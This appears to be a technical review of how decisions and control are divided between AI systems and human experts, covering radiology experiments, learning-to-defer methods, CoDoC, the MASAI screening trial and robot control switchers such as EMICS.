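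CheXpert was better than 78 percent of the radiologists at ranking patients by their likelihood of disease. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a middling one.

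Extra information should not make a person worse on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for the radiologist's final estimate:

log odds of disease = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(*O*)

Here *O* is the odds of disease from the radiologist's own reading, and *L* is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply them. For correct reasoning, *b* and *d* must both equal 1, and *L* must account for what the radiologist has already seen in the same X-ray. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. For example, a prediction with an *L* of 4 multiplied the odds by only about 1.4.

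They also calculated *L* as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50 percent chance of disease, and the AI reports 30 percent. The AI's figure may be evidence against disease, because the AI processed the same shadow and gave a lower estimate. A radiologist who ignores this overlap would treat the figure as evidence for disease, because it is well above 10 percent. Ignoring the overlap pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of the assessments. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of this mistake, in which the AI's ability and the amount of overlap determine whether its advice helps or harms.

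Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to allocate cases of possible airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. Their rule used the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing.

If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost a great deal, radiologists would decide 51 percent, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate allocation also saved $4.90 per case compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist. Combining the two seldom helped, because when the AI was confident, it did better alone than a radiologist who had seen its prediction, and when it was uncertain, its prediction made the radiologist perform worse.

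This conflicts with the result of Sun and colleagues, whose arbiter beat the software only when it could send a radiologist the software's output. Agarwal and colleagues considered one condition at a time and calculated their rule's results from the experiment without testing the rule on radiologists. In addition, 48 percent of the radiologists did improve with the AI's help. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which radiologists who were better judges of their own accuracy gained more.

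In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar policy from a fact-checking experiment. They found it best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. They recommend showing people the AI's prediction on the cases they handle, but this had negligible benefit. People gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own evidence, and they made less effort when they saw a confident prediction.

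### How allocation changes effort

If a person's effort depends on the allocation, a designer cannot treat their past accuracy as fixed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) analyse this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, using a model of an employer, a worker and an AI. The worker's interests differ somewhat from the employer's. For example, a driver may want to go through a friend's town for lunch, while the employer wants the fastest route.

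The model has four steps:

1. The employer gives either the worker or the AI the final decision.
2. The worker chooses how much effort to make. An effort of *e* gives the worker a probability *e* of finding out what each option is worth, at a personal cost that rises with *e*.
3. The AI finds this out with probability *E*. Whichever of the two lacks the final decision reports what it has found.
4. The party with the final decision chooses. If it has found nothing, it follows the other's report, and if neither has found anything, nothing happens.

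The AI always recommends the employer's favourite option, which is worth 1 to the employer and only β × *b* to the worker. The worker prefers a different option, which is worth α to the employer and *b* to the worker.

When the AI decides, the worker's effort matters only if the AI finds nothing, which has probability 1 − *E*. When the worker decides, effort always matters, but the AI's recommendation provides a fallback worth *E* × β × *b* on average. If effort costs the worker *e*²/2, the worker's best effort level is (1 − *E*) × *b* when the AI decides and (1 − *E* × β) × *b* when the worker decides. The second is larger whenever β is below 1.

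The employer's payoff is *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α when the AI decides, and *e* × α + (1 − *e*) × *E* when the worker decides. Take α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8:

| AI's chance of success (*E*) | Worker's effort if the AI decides | Employer's payoff | Worker's effort if the worker decides | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
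| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.715 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

At *E* = 0.6, the AI succeeds more often than the worker does under either arrangement, but the employer still does better by letting the worker decide, entirely because the worker makes less effort when the AI has the final decision. If the worker's effort stayed at 0.56 whoever decided, giving the AI the final decision would be worth 0.80, and the employer should choose it. With the lower effort, giving this AI the final decision is worth slightly less to the employer than having no AI at all. At *E* = 0.9, the AI is reliable enough that the lost effort matters little.

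For the same reason, an employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best one available. Athey and colleagues also describe conditions in which the employer benefits from using an AI whose recommendations the worker dislikes, because the worker then tries harder to avoid them.

The model is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly effort responds in a real workplace. It also covers a standing allocation of authority, in which the worker makes an effort before knowing whether the AI has succeeded. An arbiter that assigns individual cases can change that timing. If a radiologist learns before reading a scan that the decision will be theirs and not an AI's, nothing in the model implies that they will put less effort into it. The problem remains for preparation that must come earlier, such as keeping up a skill or following a situation closely enough to take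 over.

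## Setting the rule for single decisions

For a single case, the arbiter should choose the agent with the lower expected loss. Let a wrong answer be a loss of 1, and let *a* be the AI's chance of being right, *h* the person's chance, and *c* the loss from using the person's time. Leaving the case with the AI has an expected loss of 1 − *a*, while deferring it to the person has an expected loss of (1 − *h*) + *c*. The arbiter should therefore defer when *h* − *c* is greater than *a*.

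Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of reading a scan correctly, a radiologist has an 88 percent chance, and the penalty for using the radiologist's time is 0.05. Deferring to the radiologist is worth 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83, which is more than 0.80, so the case goes to the radiologist. If the penalty were 0.10, the case would stay with the AI. Someone has to choose the penalty, and 0.05 means that avoiding one error is worth 20 of the radiologist's readings.

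If the radiologist is right on 88 percent of scans of every kind, the rule reduces to Chow's fixed threshold, and the arbiter defers to the radiologist whenever the AI's chance of being right is below 0.83. If the radiologist's reliability varies across kinds of scan, the threshold must vary with it.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Take 100 mammograms with similar AI scores, four of which show cancer. The AI clears all 100 and is right on 96. A radiologist would find three of the four cancers but recall nine healthy women, and so be right on 90. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's errors are as bad as 80 false alarms and the radiologist's are as bad as 29. The arbiter should therefore send these cases to the radiologist, despite the radiologist's lower accuracy, unless the burden of 100 readings is greater than that of 51 false alarms.

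### When the person's time is limited

A price on each referral does not cap the number of referrals. Suppose 1,000 scans fall into five groups, and a reading again costs 0.05:

| Group | Scans | AI's chance (*a*) | Radiologist's chance (*h*) | Gain from deferring (*h* − *c* − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 100 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Unusual | 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Difficult | 150 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
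| Moderate | 250 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Easy | 400 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.07 |

Without a cap, the arbiter refers all 500 unusual, difficult and moderate scans to the radiologist. If the radiologist can read only 200, the arbiter should rank the scans by expected gain and refer the top 200, which are all 100 unusual scans and 100 of the 150 difficult ones. This raises the threshold from a gain of 0 to 0.13, the value of one more reading. Raising the cost of a reading from 0.05 to 0.18 would have the same effect. The scan in the opening example is moderate, so it now stays with the AI.

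This allocation gets 851 scans right on average, compared with 803 for the AI alone and 880 without the cap. An arbiter that referred the 200 scans the AI was least confident about would get only 835 right, because half of its referrals would be blurred scans that the radiologist can hardly read either.

When scans arrive one at a time, the arbiter cannot rank them all before it acts. It can use past cases to find a threshold that refers an average of 200 scans in every 1,000, but the number will vary. If the scans are independent, about one in six batches of 1,000 will produce more than 212 referrals.

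When experts are referred more cases than they can clear, the surplus has to wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for this waiting in the rule. In its experiments, a wrong answer from a language model carries a penalty of 1, a referral 0.25, and each waiting case 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35 percent chance of clearing one case in each round, so a case that joins the queue behind *b* others is cleared after (*b* + 1)/0.35 rounds on average. In the last round, the arbiter refers a case only if the model's chance of being right is below a threshold, which the paper's formulas put at 0.69 when the queue is empty, 0.35 with four cases waiting, and 0.09 with seven. In earlier rounds, a referral also delays later ones, which lowers the thresholds further.

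The arbiter in this study also has to learn how reliable the model is, but it receives the correct answer only for the cases it refers. If an early estimate of the model's accuracy is too high, the arbiter stops referring cases and no longer gets the evidence that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate until enough reviews have come back.

To measure confidence, they asked small Qwen models each question 20 times and counted how many answers agreed. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on a set of medical exam questions. When all 20 answers agreed, the 4-billion-parameter model was right only 79 percent of the time. On these questions, an arbiter that treated agreement as the probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version that learned from reviews. The experts in these experiments were simulated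 and always right, so the results cover the queue and the model's confidence but not human error.

### Learning the rule from past cases

The arbiter has to estimate how likely each agent is to be right on cases that neither has seen before. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the AI and the deferral rule together. Each past case supplies the input, the right answer and the person's answer, the same joint data the break-even calculation needs. The person may have used information the AI never gets, such as a conversation with the patient, but training can still identify the cases where that information helps if the input gives some sign of them.

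The true loss is the total number of errors the system makes, counting the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it defers. Training cannot easily minimise this number. A neural network learns through small changes to its weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss. But the number of errors changes only in jumps, when a decision flips, and most small changes to the weights flip no decisions, so training usually has no direction to follow.

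The usual remedy is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth quantity that training lowers in place of the error count. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the AI's list of possible answers. For a scan that is either healthy or diseased, the network divides a total of 1 among three options: healthy, diseased and defer. If *q* is the share an option receives, the loss on one past case is

−log *q*(right answer) − *r* × log *q*(defer)

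where *r* is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The first term falls as the right answer's share grows. The second falls as the share for deferring grows, and it counts only in cases where deferring would have worked.

In the opening example, leaving out the cost of time, the average loss is lowest when the AI's likelier answer receives a share of 0.80/1.88 = 0.43, the other answer 0.20/1.88 = 0.11, and deferring 0.88/1.88 = 0.47. Dividing by 1.88, which is 1 plus the person's chance of being right, shrinks all three shares in proportion, so the best option still has the largest share.

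The surrogate is *consistent*, meaning that if training could choose any function and had unlimited data, the function with the lowest surrogate loss would make the same decisions as the optimal rule. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for functions that don't reach the minimum, using a related surrogate for choosing among agents that have finished training. If the surrogate loss is *u* above its minimum, the system's average cost is at most 2 × √(*C* × *u*) above the minimum average cost, where *C* is the largest possible cost of a case. With *C* = 1, a surrogate gap of 0.01 still allows up to 20 extra errors per 100 cases. To guarantee no more than two, the gap must be at most 0.0001.

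Consistency alone does not make a rule good, because real networks cannot represent every function and real datasets are finite. But a loss without it can fail badly. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of the loss that Madras and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the network learned never to defer. Its own training loss kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so keeping every case always appeared to give a lower loss.

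### What joint training adds

A simpler method trains the AI on its own, trains a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compares the two models' confidences. This method is consistent too, but it doesn't let the AI specialise. Suppose a simple model can learn one group of patients well but not two, and the person already handles the larger group perfectly. Training the model alone fits it to both groups and may leave it doing badly on each, while training it with the deferral rule lets it concentrate on the smaller group.

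Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 artificial datasets of that kind, using linear models. Joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than comparing separate confidences, but only with a setting that drops the first term of the loss for every case the person got right. With the loss as given above, the two methods did equally well.

On CIFAR-10, a simulated expert knew some of the ten categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. Joint training gained about one percentage point with the full training set and nearly eight (70.1 against 62.3 percent) with 2,000 images. The methods were about equal at detecting hate speech in tweets. Joint training is therefore most useful when data are scarce or the model is too simple for the whole task.

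Averages can also hide unfairness between groups. In the hate-speech experiment, the researchers compared how often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the AI alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.45 when an arbiter chose between them by comparing confidences, so a fair second agent does not guarantee a fair combination. Joint training did not make the gap significantly smaller.

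Few organisations have a person's answer for every training case. Mozannar and Sontag simulated this shortage with 5,000 images with human labels and 50,000 without. They trained a model on the first set to predict whether a typical person would get an image wrong, then used its predictions in place of the missing human labels in the second. Predicting errors is enough because the loss depends only on whether the person's answer is right, and it is easier than predicting the answer itself.

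The resulting system was 96.3 percent accurate and deferred about half of the images. A typical person alone scored 95.2 percent, and an arbiter that compared separate confidences scored 95.1 percent. The filled-in labels account for only a small part of the improvement. A network that trained first on the 50,000 images and then learned to defer from the other 5,000, with no labels filled in, scored 96.0 percent.

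### Several experts and imperfect answers

With several experts, the optimal rule still picks the option with the best chance, after costs, but it is harder to learn. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a surrogate can be consistent and still train badly. In the loss above, every expert who was right on a case adds a term. A case that four experts got right therefore has five times as much weight in training as one that they all got wrong, and only one of its five terms favours the AI's own right answer. Adding experts who know the same things can thus leave the AI undertrained.

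An earlier correction counts only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. This lowers the scores of the other correct experts, and the score of a specialist in rare cases may never recover. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by giving each expert a separate output, which estimates that expert's chance of being right regardless of the others. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, their loss function did better than the standard one in all 36 matched comparisons.

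Experts also go off shift or get tired. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the list of available experts change from case to case. The arbiter gets feedback only on whether the agent it chose was right, so it must sometimes pick an agent at random to keep learning about those it has stopped choosing.

The arbiter can also decide what an expert sees. Sun and colleagues' arbiter, for example, sent some X-rays to a radiologist along with the software's output. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* treats each pairing of an expert with a source of information as a separate option with its own fee.

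All these methods use the chosen agent's answer unchanged, which wastes answers that are wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a weather forecaster is on average 3 degrees too high, and the remaining error has a variance of 1. The forecaster's average squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. If the arbiter's own model has an average squared error of 4 and asking for a forecast adds a penalty of 1, asking is worse, with a total of 11. If the arbiter subtracts 3 degrees from the forecast, the forecast's average squared error falls to 1, and asking is better, with a total of 2.

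*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns such corrections while it learns which expert to ask. The two tasks interfere, because an expert looks worse than necessary until the correction is good, and an arbiter that stops asking that expert too early never improves the correction. On four test streams, the algorithm had lower total costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. A controller that edits answers is not purely an arbiter, since it may output an answer that neither agent gave. The theory also assumes that asking does not change the answer, but a person who discovers that the controller always subtracts 3 degrees from their answers may start adding 3 degrees.

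### CoDoC: deferral for a finished model

A hospital that cannot retrain its diagnostic system can use the two-stage method, which leaves the system unchanged and fits only the allocation rule. The hospital fits this rule to past cases on which both the system and the clinicians gave an opinion. This method gives up the specialisation that joint training allows.

CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind, works this way. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease, but it never processes the image.

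From these, CoDoC estimates how much better the clinician does than the AI at each score, using a weight for how much missed disease matters relative to false alarms. It defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better, which are usually in the middle of the range. Cancers are rare in screening data, so there may be few at any one score, and CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing worked better than a plain search for the best thresholds when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases, and equally well with large datasets.

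The main test used the records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. In the following 39 months, biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them. In normal practice, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the system recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

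| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC would have cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, while finding as many cancers as the two readers. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, report 25 percent fewer false alarms, although the reduction calculated from the preprint's specificities is about a fifth. The setting that finds more cancers also raises false alarms from 3.9 to 4.9 percent of healthy women. The researchers counted this specificity as no worse because their test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points.

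In a smaller American test with a different AI, radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 96.7 percent and a specificity of 84.5 percent. CoDoC matched the sensitivity and raised the specificity to 90.9 percent with about half the readings. The test included only about 30 examinations with cancer, so the sensitivity estimates are imprecise.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening, using X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka and five commercial AI systems, all of which did better than the radiologists. CoDoC raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points but did not improve the two best. To find out whether a better rule existed for those two, they trained a far more flexible rule on the test cases themselves. Even that rule barely improved on the AI, so no rule that used only the AI's score could have helped much. A designer can run the same check on past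 records before installing an arbiter.

The study used only past records, so no clinic acted on CoDoC's allocations during it. A threshold chosen from old records may not suit new patients or equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal care at 12 sites, they found a shift in the data and had to recalibrate the threshold.

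### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, tested allocation on patients as they arrived. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

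In the AI-supported group, Transpara software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. About 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. The AI never decided a case alone, so this arbiter determined how many radiologists read each examination rather than choosing between a radiologist and the AI.

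The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They matter because they show which cancers a lighter reading schedule might miss.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
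| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This met the trial's goal but did not establish that AI support reduces the rate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports a 44 percent reduction in radiologists' screen-reading workload.

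The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Most of the rise came from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began.

MASAI does not isolate the effect of allocation, because the AI also marked suspicious findings on the mammograms for the readers, according to Lund University, which took part in the study. Removing a second reader from most examinations is unlikely to uncover more cancers by itself, so the marks probably account for much of the extra detection. Separating the two effects would require more groups of women, such as one in which the risk score determined the number of readers but the radiologists did not see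 the marks.

The trial tested only one threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, a 2026 report on the GEMINI study, modelled two other rules for sending examinations to a single human reader. One would have cut the workload by 44 percent but missed one cancer that double reading found, while the other would have cut it by 37 percent and missed none. A difference of one cancer is too small to show which rule is better.

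### People who receive only the hard cases

A simulated expert has a fixed chance of being right on each kind of case, regardless of how many cases it gets or what came before them. The clinicians in CoDoC's records were real, but they read easy and hard cases together, with no arbiter selecting their cases. MASAI's radiologists also read every examination at least once. None of this evidence shows how well people work when they know an arbiter has kept the easy cases from them.

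Deferred cases may take more of the experts' time than the records show. CoDoC reduced readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, but this count treats all readings as equally long. If a deferred mammogram takes twice as long to read as an average one, the saving in time falls from two-thirds to one-third. Saketos and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own model, since questions that leave an AI unsure may also take an expert longer.

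Accuracy may also rise or fall. Cancer was present in about 16 of every 1,000 women in the English records. If the deferred third of examinations contained two-thirds of the cancers, a reader would see cancer twice as often and might recall women more readily, which would find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Readers might also concentrate harder on cases they know to be difficult, or tire sooner without easy ones in between.

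A radiologist who knows how CoDoC works can infer from a referral that the AI's score was probably in the middle of the range, even without seeing it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, seeing a middling prediction made radiologists less accurate. It is unknown whether inferring one has the same effect.

A designer should therefore estimate *h* and *c* from people doing the job that the arbiter will give them. The designer can do this in a trial period in which clinicians receive only the deferred cases, and then reset the threshold. Mixing in some easy cases would keep the work closer to the conditions under which the original records were made, but would save less time.

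## Switching control during a continuing task

The rules for single decisions do not carry over to continuing control, because each action affects the situation that follows. For example, a driver who takes a bend badly leaves the car in a worse position for whoever drives next. Each handover also carries a penalty, so the best choice of driver depends on who is already driving and how long the present conditions will last.

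### The decision at each step

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, describe the problem as a two-layer Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions in sequence, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The arbiter's choice of agent is one layer, and the agent's choice of action is the other. Each step has four parts:

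1. The arbiter observes the state, such as the traffic and the obstacles ahead, and notes which agent acted in the previous step.
2. It chooses an agent for this step.
3. That agent acts. The model describes each agent by how likely it is to take each action in each state.
4. The state and the action determine how likely each next state is.

Each step can add three costs. The environment cost depends on what happens, such as driving over a stone. The control cost comes from using the chosen agent, and for a person it is mainly their attention. The switching cost applies only when the chosen agent differs from the previous one. The arbiter tries to minimise their expected sum over the whole task.

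Given all the probabilities, the arbiter can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, it only compares the agents' immediate costs. At the step before, it adds to each agent's immediate costs the expected cost of continuing from the state that agent would leave behind, with that agent as the previous agent. Repeating this back to the first step produces a table of the best agent for every combination of step, state and previous agent.

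### How long a hard stretch has to last

Suppose that on a hard stretch of road, each step adds a loss of 1.0 if the machine drives and 0.7 if the person drives (0.6 for the driving and 0.1 for their attention). Each step with the person driving then saves 0.3. Each switch adds a loss of 2, so taking over and handing back adds 4. Since 4/0.3 is about 13.3, the takeover reduces the total loss only if the stretch lasts at least 14 steps. If the journey ends with the hard stretch, the person doesn't have to hand back control, and seven steps are enough.

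The same reasoning applies to handing control back to the machine. Suppose that on an easy stretch the machine incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step and the person 0.3, including the demand on their attention. Switching to the machine saves 0.2 per step. If another hard stretch follows, the person will have to take over again, so the two switches are worthwhile only if the easy stretch lasts more than 20 steps. On an easy stretch of ten steps, the arbiter should leave the machine in control if it is already driving, but leave the person in control if they have just come through one hard stretch and are about to enter another. The arbiter therefore has to consider which agent was previously in control as well as the road.

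### Learning when to switch

An arbiter usually has to learn how a particular person drives. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2-MC, does this over repeated drives by counting how often each driver takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each next state. It uses these counts to estimate the probabilities, with a range of plausible values around each estimate that narrows as the counts grow.

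Before each drive, the algorithm plans as if the most favourable values in those ranges were true. It may therefore overrate a driver with a short record and give them control, and the new data then correct the estimate. This avoids the problem that Saketos and colleagues identified, in which an arbiter stops choosing an agent and so never gets the data that would correct its mistaken estimate of that agent. On a real road, however, it would mean giving control to someone who may drive badly, partly to measure how well they drive.

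The researchers measure success by *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best possible switching policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that with high probability the total regret is at most about

*L* × *S* × √(*A* × *T*)

where *L* is the number of steps in a drive, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions, and *T* the total number of steps so far. This bound is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than *T*. When the number of steps quadruples, the bound on the total extra cost only doubles, so the bound on the average extra cost per step halves. In the long run, the arbiter does almost as well as the best policy.

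The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. The driving simulation has ten steps per drive, about 1,875 states and three actions. After 200,000 steps, the formula still allows an average extra cost of about 73 per step, if the missing constants are 1. Hitting a car in the simulation costs only 10, so the guarantee is uninformative at that point, and the evidence that the algorithm learns in reasonable time has to come from the simulation results.

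In the simulation, a car moves forward through three lanes of cells. Road cells carry no penalty, while grass has a penalty of 2, a stone 4 and another car 10. The researchers trained the machine driver on roads without traffic, where it is close to perfect. The simulated human driver is a formula that estimates the penalty of each cell ahead, with some random error, and steers toward the lowest. This driver does better than the machine in heavy traffic and worse on empty roads.

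With one such pair of drivers, the algorithm learned during 20,000 drives to use the machine on empty roads and the human in traffic. When switching and human control carried no penalty, it gave the human control more often. Its regret grew more and more slowly, while the regret from using either driver alone grew at a constant rate. But UCRL2, a general-purpose learning algorithm, did about as well.

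The new algorithm did much better than UCRL2 with ten pairs of drivers on similar roads. It keeps what it learns about the road separate from what it learns about the drivers, so all ten pairs can share the road data. A company with many vehicles could benefit in the same way.

All these results come from simulations, and they provide little evidence about repeated handovers. The traffic level has only a 1 or 2 percent chance of changing at each step, so most ten-step drives have the same traffic throughout. The model also assumes that each handover carries a fixed penalty and does not change how anyone drives. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that people often violate this assumption.

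### A switcher that monitors progress

The control switcher that Chiou and colleagues built for remotely operated robots does not plan ahead or estimate costs. They call it EMICS, short for Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher, and it switches when the robot makes poor progress. A path planner uses a map and the robot's destination to calculate how fast the robot should be moving. The planner ignores any obstacle that is not on the map, so this speed is an optimistic target. The error *e* is the target speed minus the robot's actual speed, and EMICS smooths it over time:

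new *E* = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × old *E*

Smoothing prevents a momentary pause from causing a switch. The robot's limited acceleration caps *e* at 0.1 metres per second. If the robot has been on target and then stops abruptly, *E* takes 20 updates to pass 0.07.

The first version of the switcher changed drivers whenever *E* passed 0.07. The researchers chose this threshold by replaying runs from an earlier experiment to find the settings that best reproduced the operators' own switches. In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. The final version uses fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large". It switches only when the error is large and the robot is not reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting out of a tight space.

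EMICS can switch control from either agent to the other. It measures how badly the agent in control is doing and switches on the assumption that the other will do better, whereas the rules for single decisions compare the two agents.

Chiou and colleagues first tested EMICS with 16 people, who drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, artificial noise in the robot's laser scanner impaired the autopilot. In another, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects while driving. Each person did one run in which both they and EMICS could switch control, and one in which only EMICS could. The researchers compared these with runs the same people had done seven months earlier, in which only the operator could switch.

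The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part in the first experiment, searched for hazard signs and for soft toys that represented victims. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner. In varying order, each person drove once without the autopilot, once when only they could switch control to or from it, and once when EMICS could switch control too.

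| Experiment | Who can switch | Average time | Workload score | Switches per run | Switches by EMICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 | none |
| Simulated robot | Operator and EMICS | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Simulated robot | EMICS | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Real robot | Nobody (operator drives) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | none | none |
| Real robot | Operator | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 | none |
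| Real robot | Operator and EMICS | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

In the simulation, both arrangements with EMICS were significantly faster than the operators' own switching, and operators found them less demanding. Practice may account for part of this, because the runs without EMICS came first. An average of 1.3 switches per run also seems too few to save 44 seconds. Operators may have concentrated better because they knew EMICS would step in; one said that the robot would "at least" do something meaningful if neglected. The two EMICS arrangements are easier to compare, because the researchers varied their order. Letting the operator switch as well saved another 18 seconds, but it added ten switches and slightly increased workload.

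On the real robot, the operators did best when only they could switch. They were significantly faster than without the autopilot. With EMICS, their speed did not differ significantly from their speed in either of the other arrangements, and they switched far more often.

### Conflicts over control

Chiou and colleagues attribute the extra switches to conflicts between EMICS and the operator. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The robot then stopped making progress towards its destination, so the error grew and EMICS gave control to the autopilot. The operator took control back, and the cycle could start again. The same thing happened when operators struggled to get through the narrowed doorway. Several operators said that they generally trusted EMICS but found it intrusive.

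The cause was a change of goal that EMICS could not detect. A large error indicates bad driving only if the driver is trying to reach the destination. A robot that is standing still produces the same error whether its operator is busy or reading a sign, but it needs the autopilot only when the operator is busy.

Runs in which EMICS switched more often also took longer, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that the conflicts slowed people down, or that EMICS intervened more when operators were already struggling. With only 12 people, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

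Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, gave the switcher two new kinds of information. A webcam tracks the operator's head to estimate whether they are looking at the control screen. A second program estimates where the operator is trying to go, from the robot's direction and its distance to each possible goal. The new version, HierEMICS, applies its rules in order of importance:

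1. If the operator is looking away and the autopilot is driving, the autopilot keeps control.
2. If the operator is looking away while in control, the autopilot takes over if the robot is moving or if the operator does not seem to be exploring.
3. If the operator is in control and exploring, they keep control.
4. Otherwise, the original EMICS rules apply.

Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site, once with each version. They had to find and inspect objects in two areas.

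| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches by either party | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time | 283 s | 272 s |

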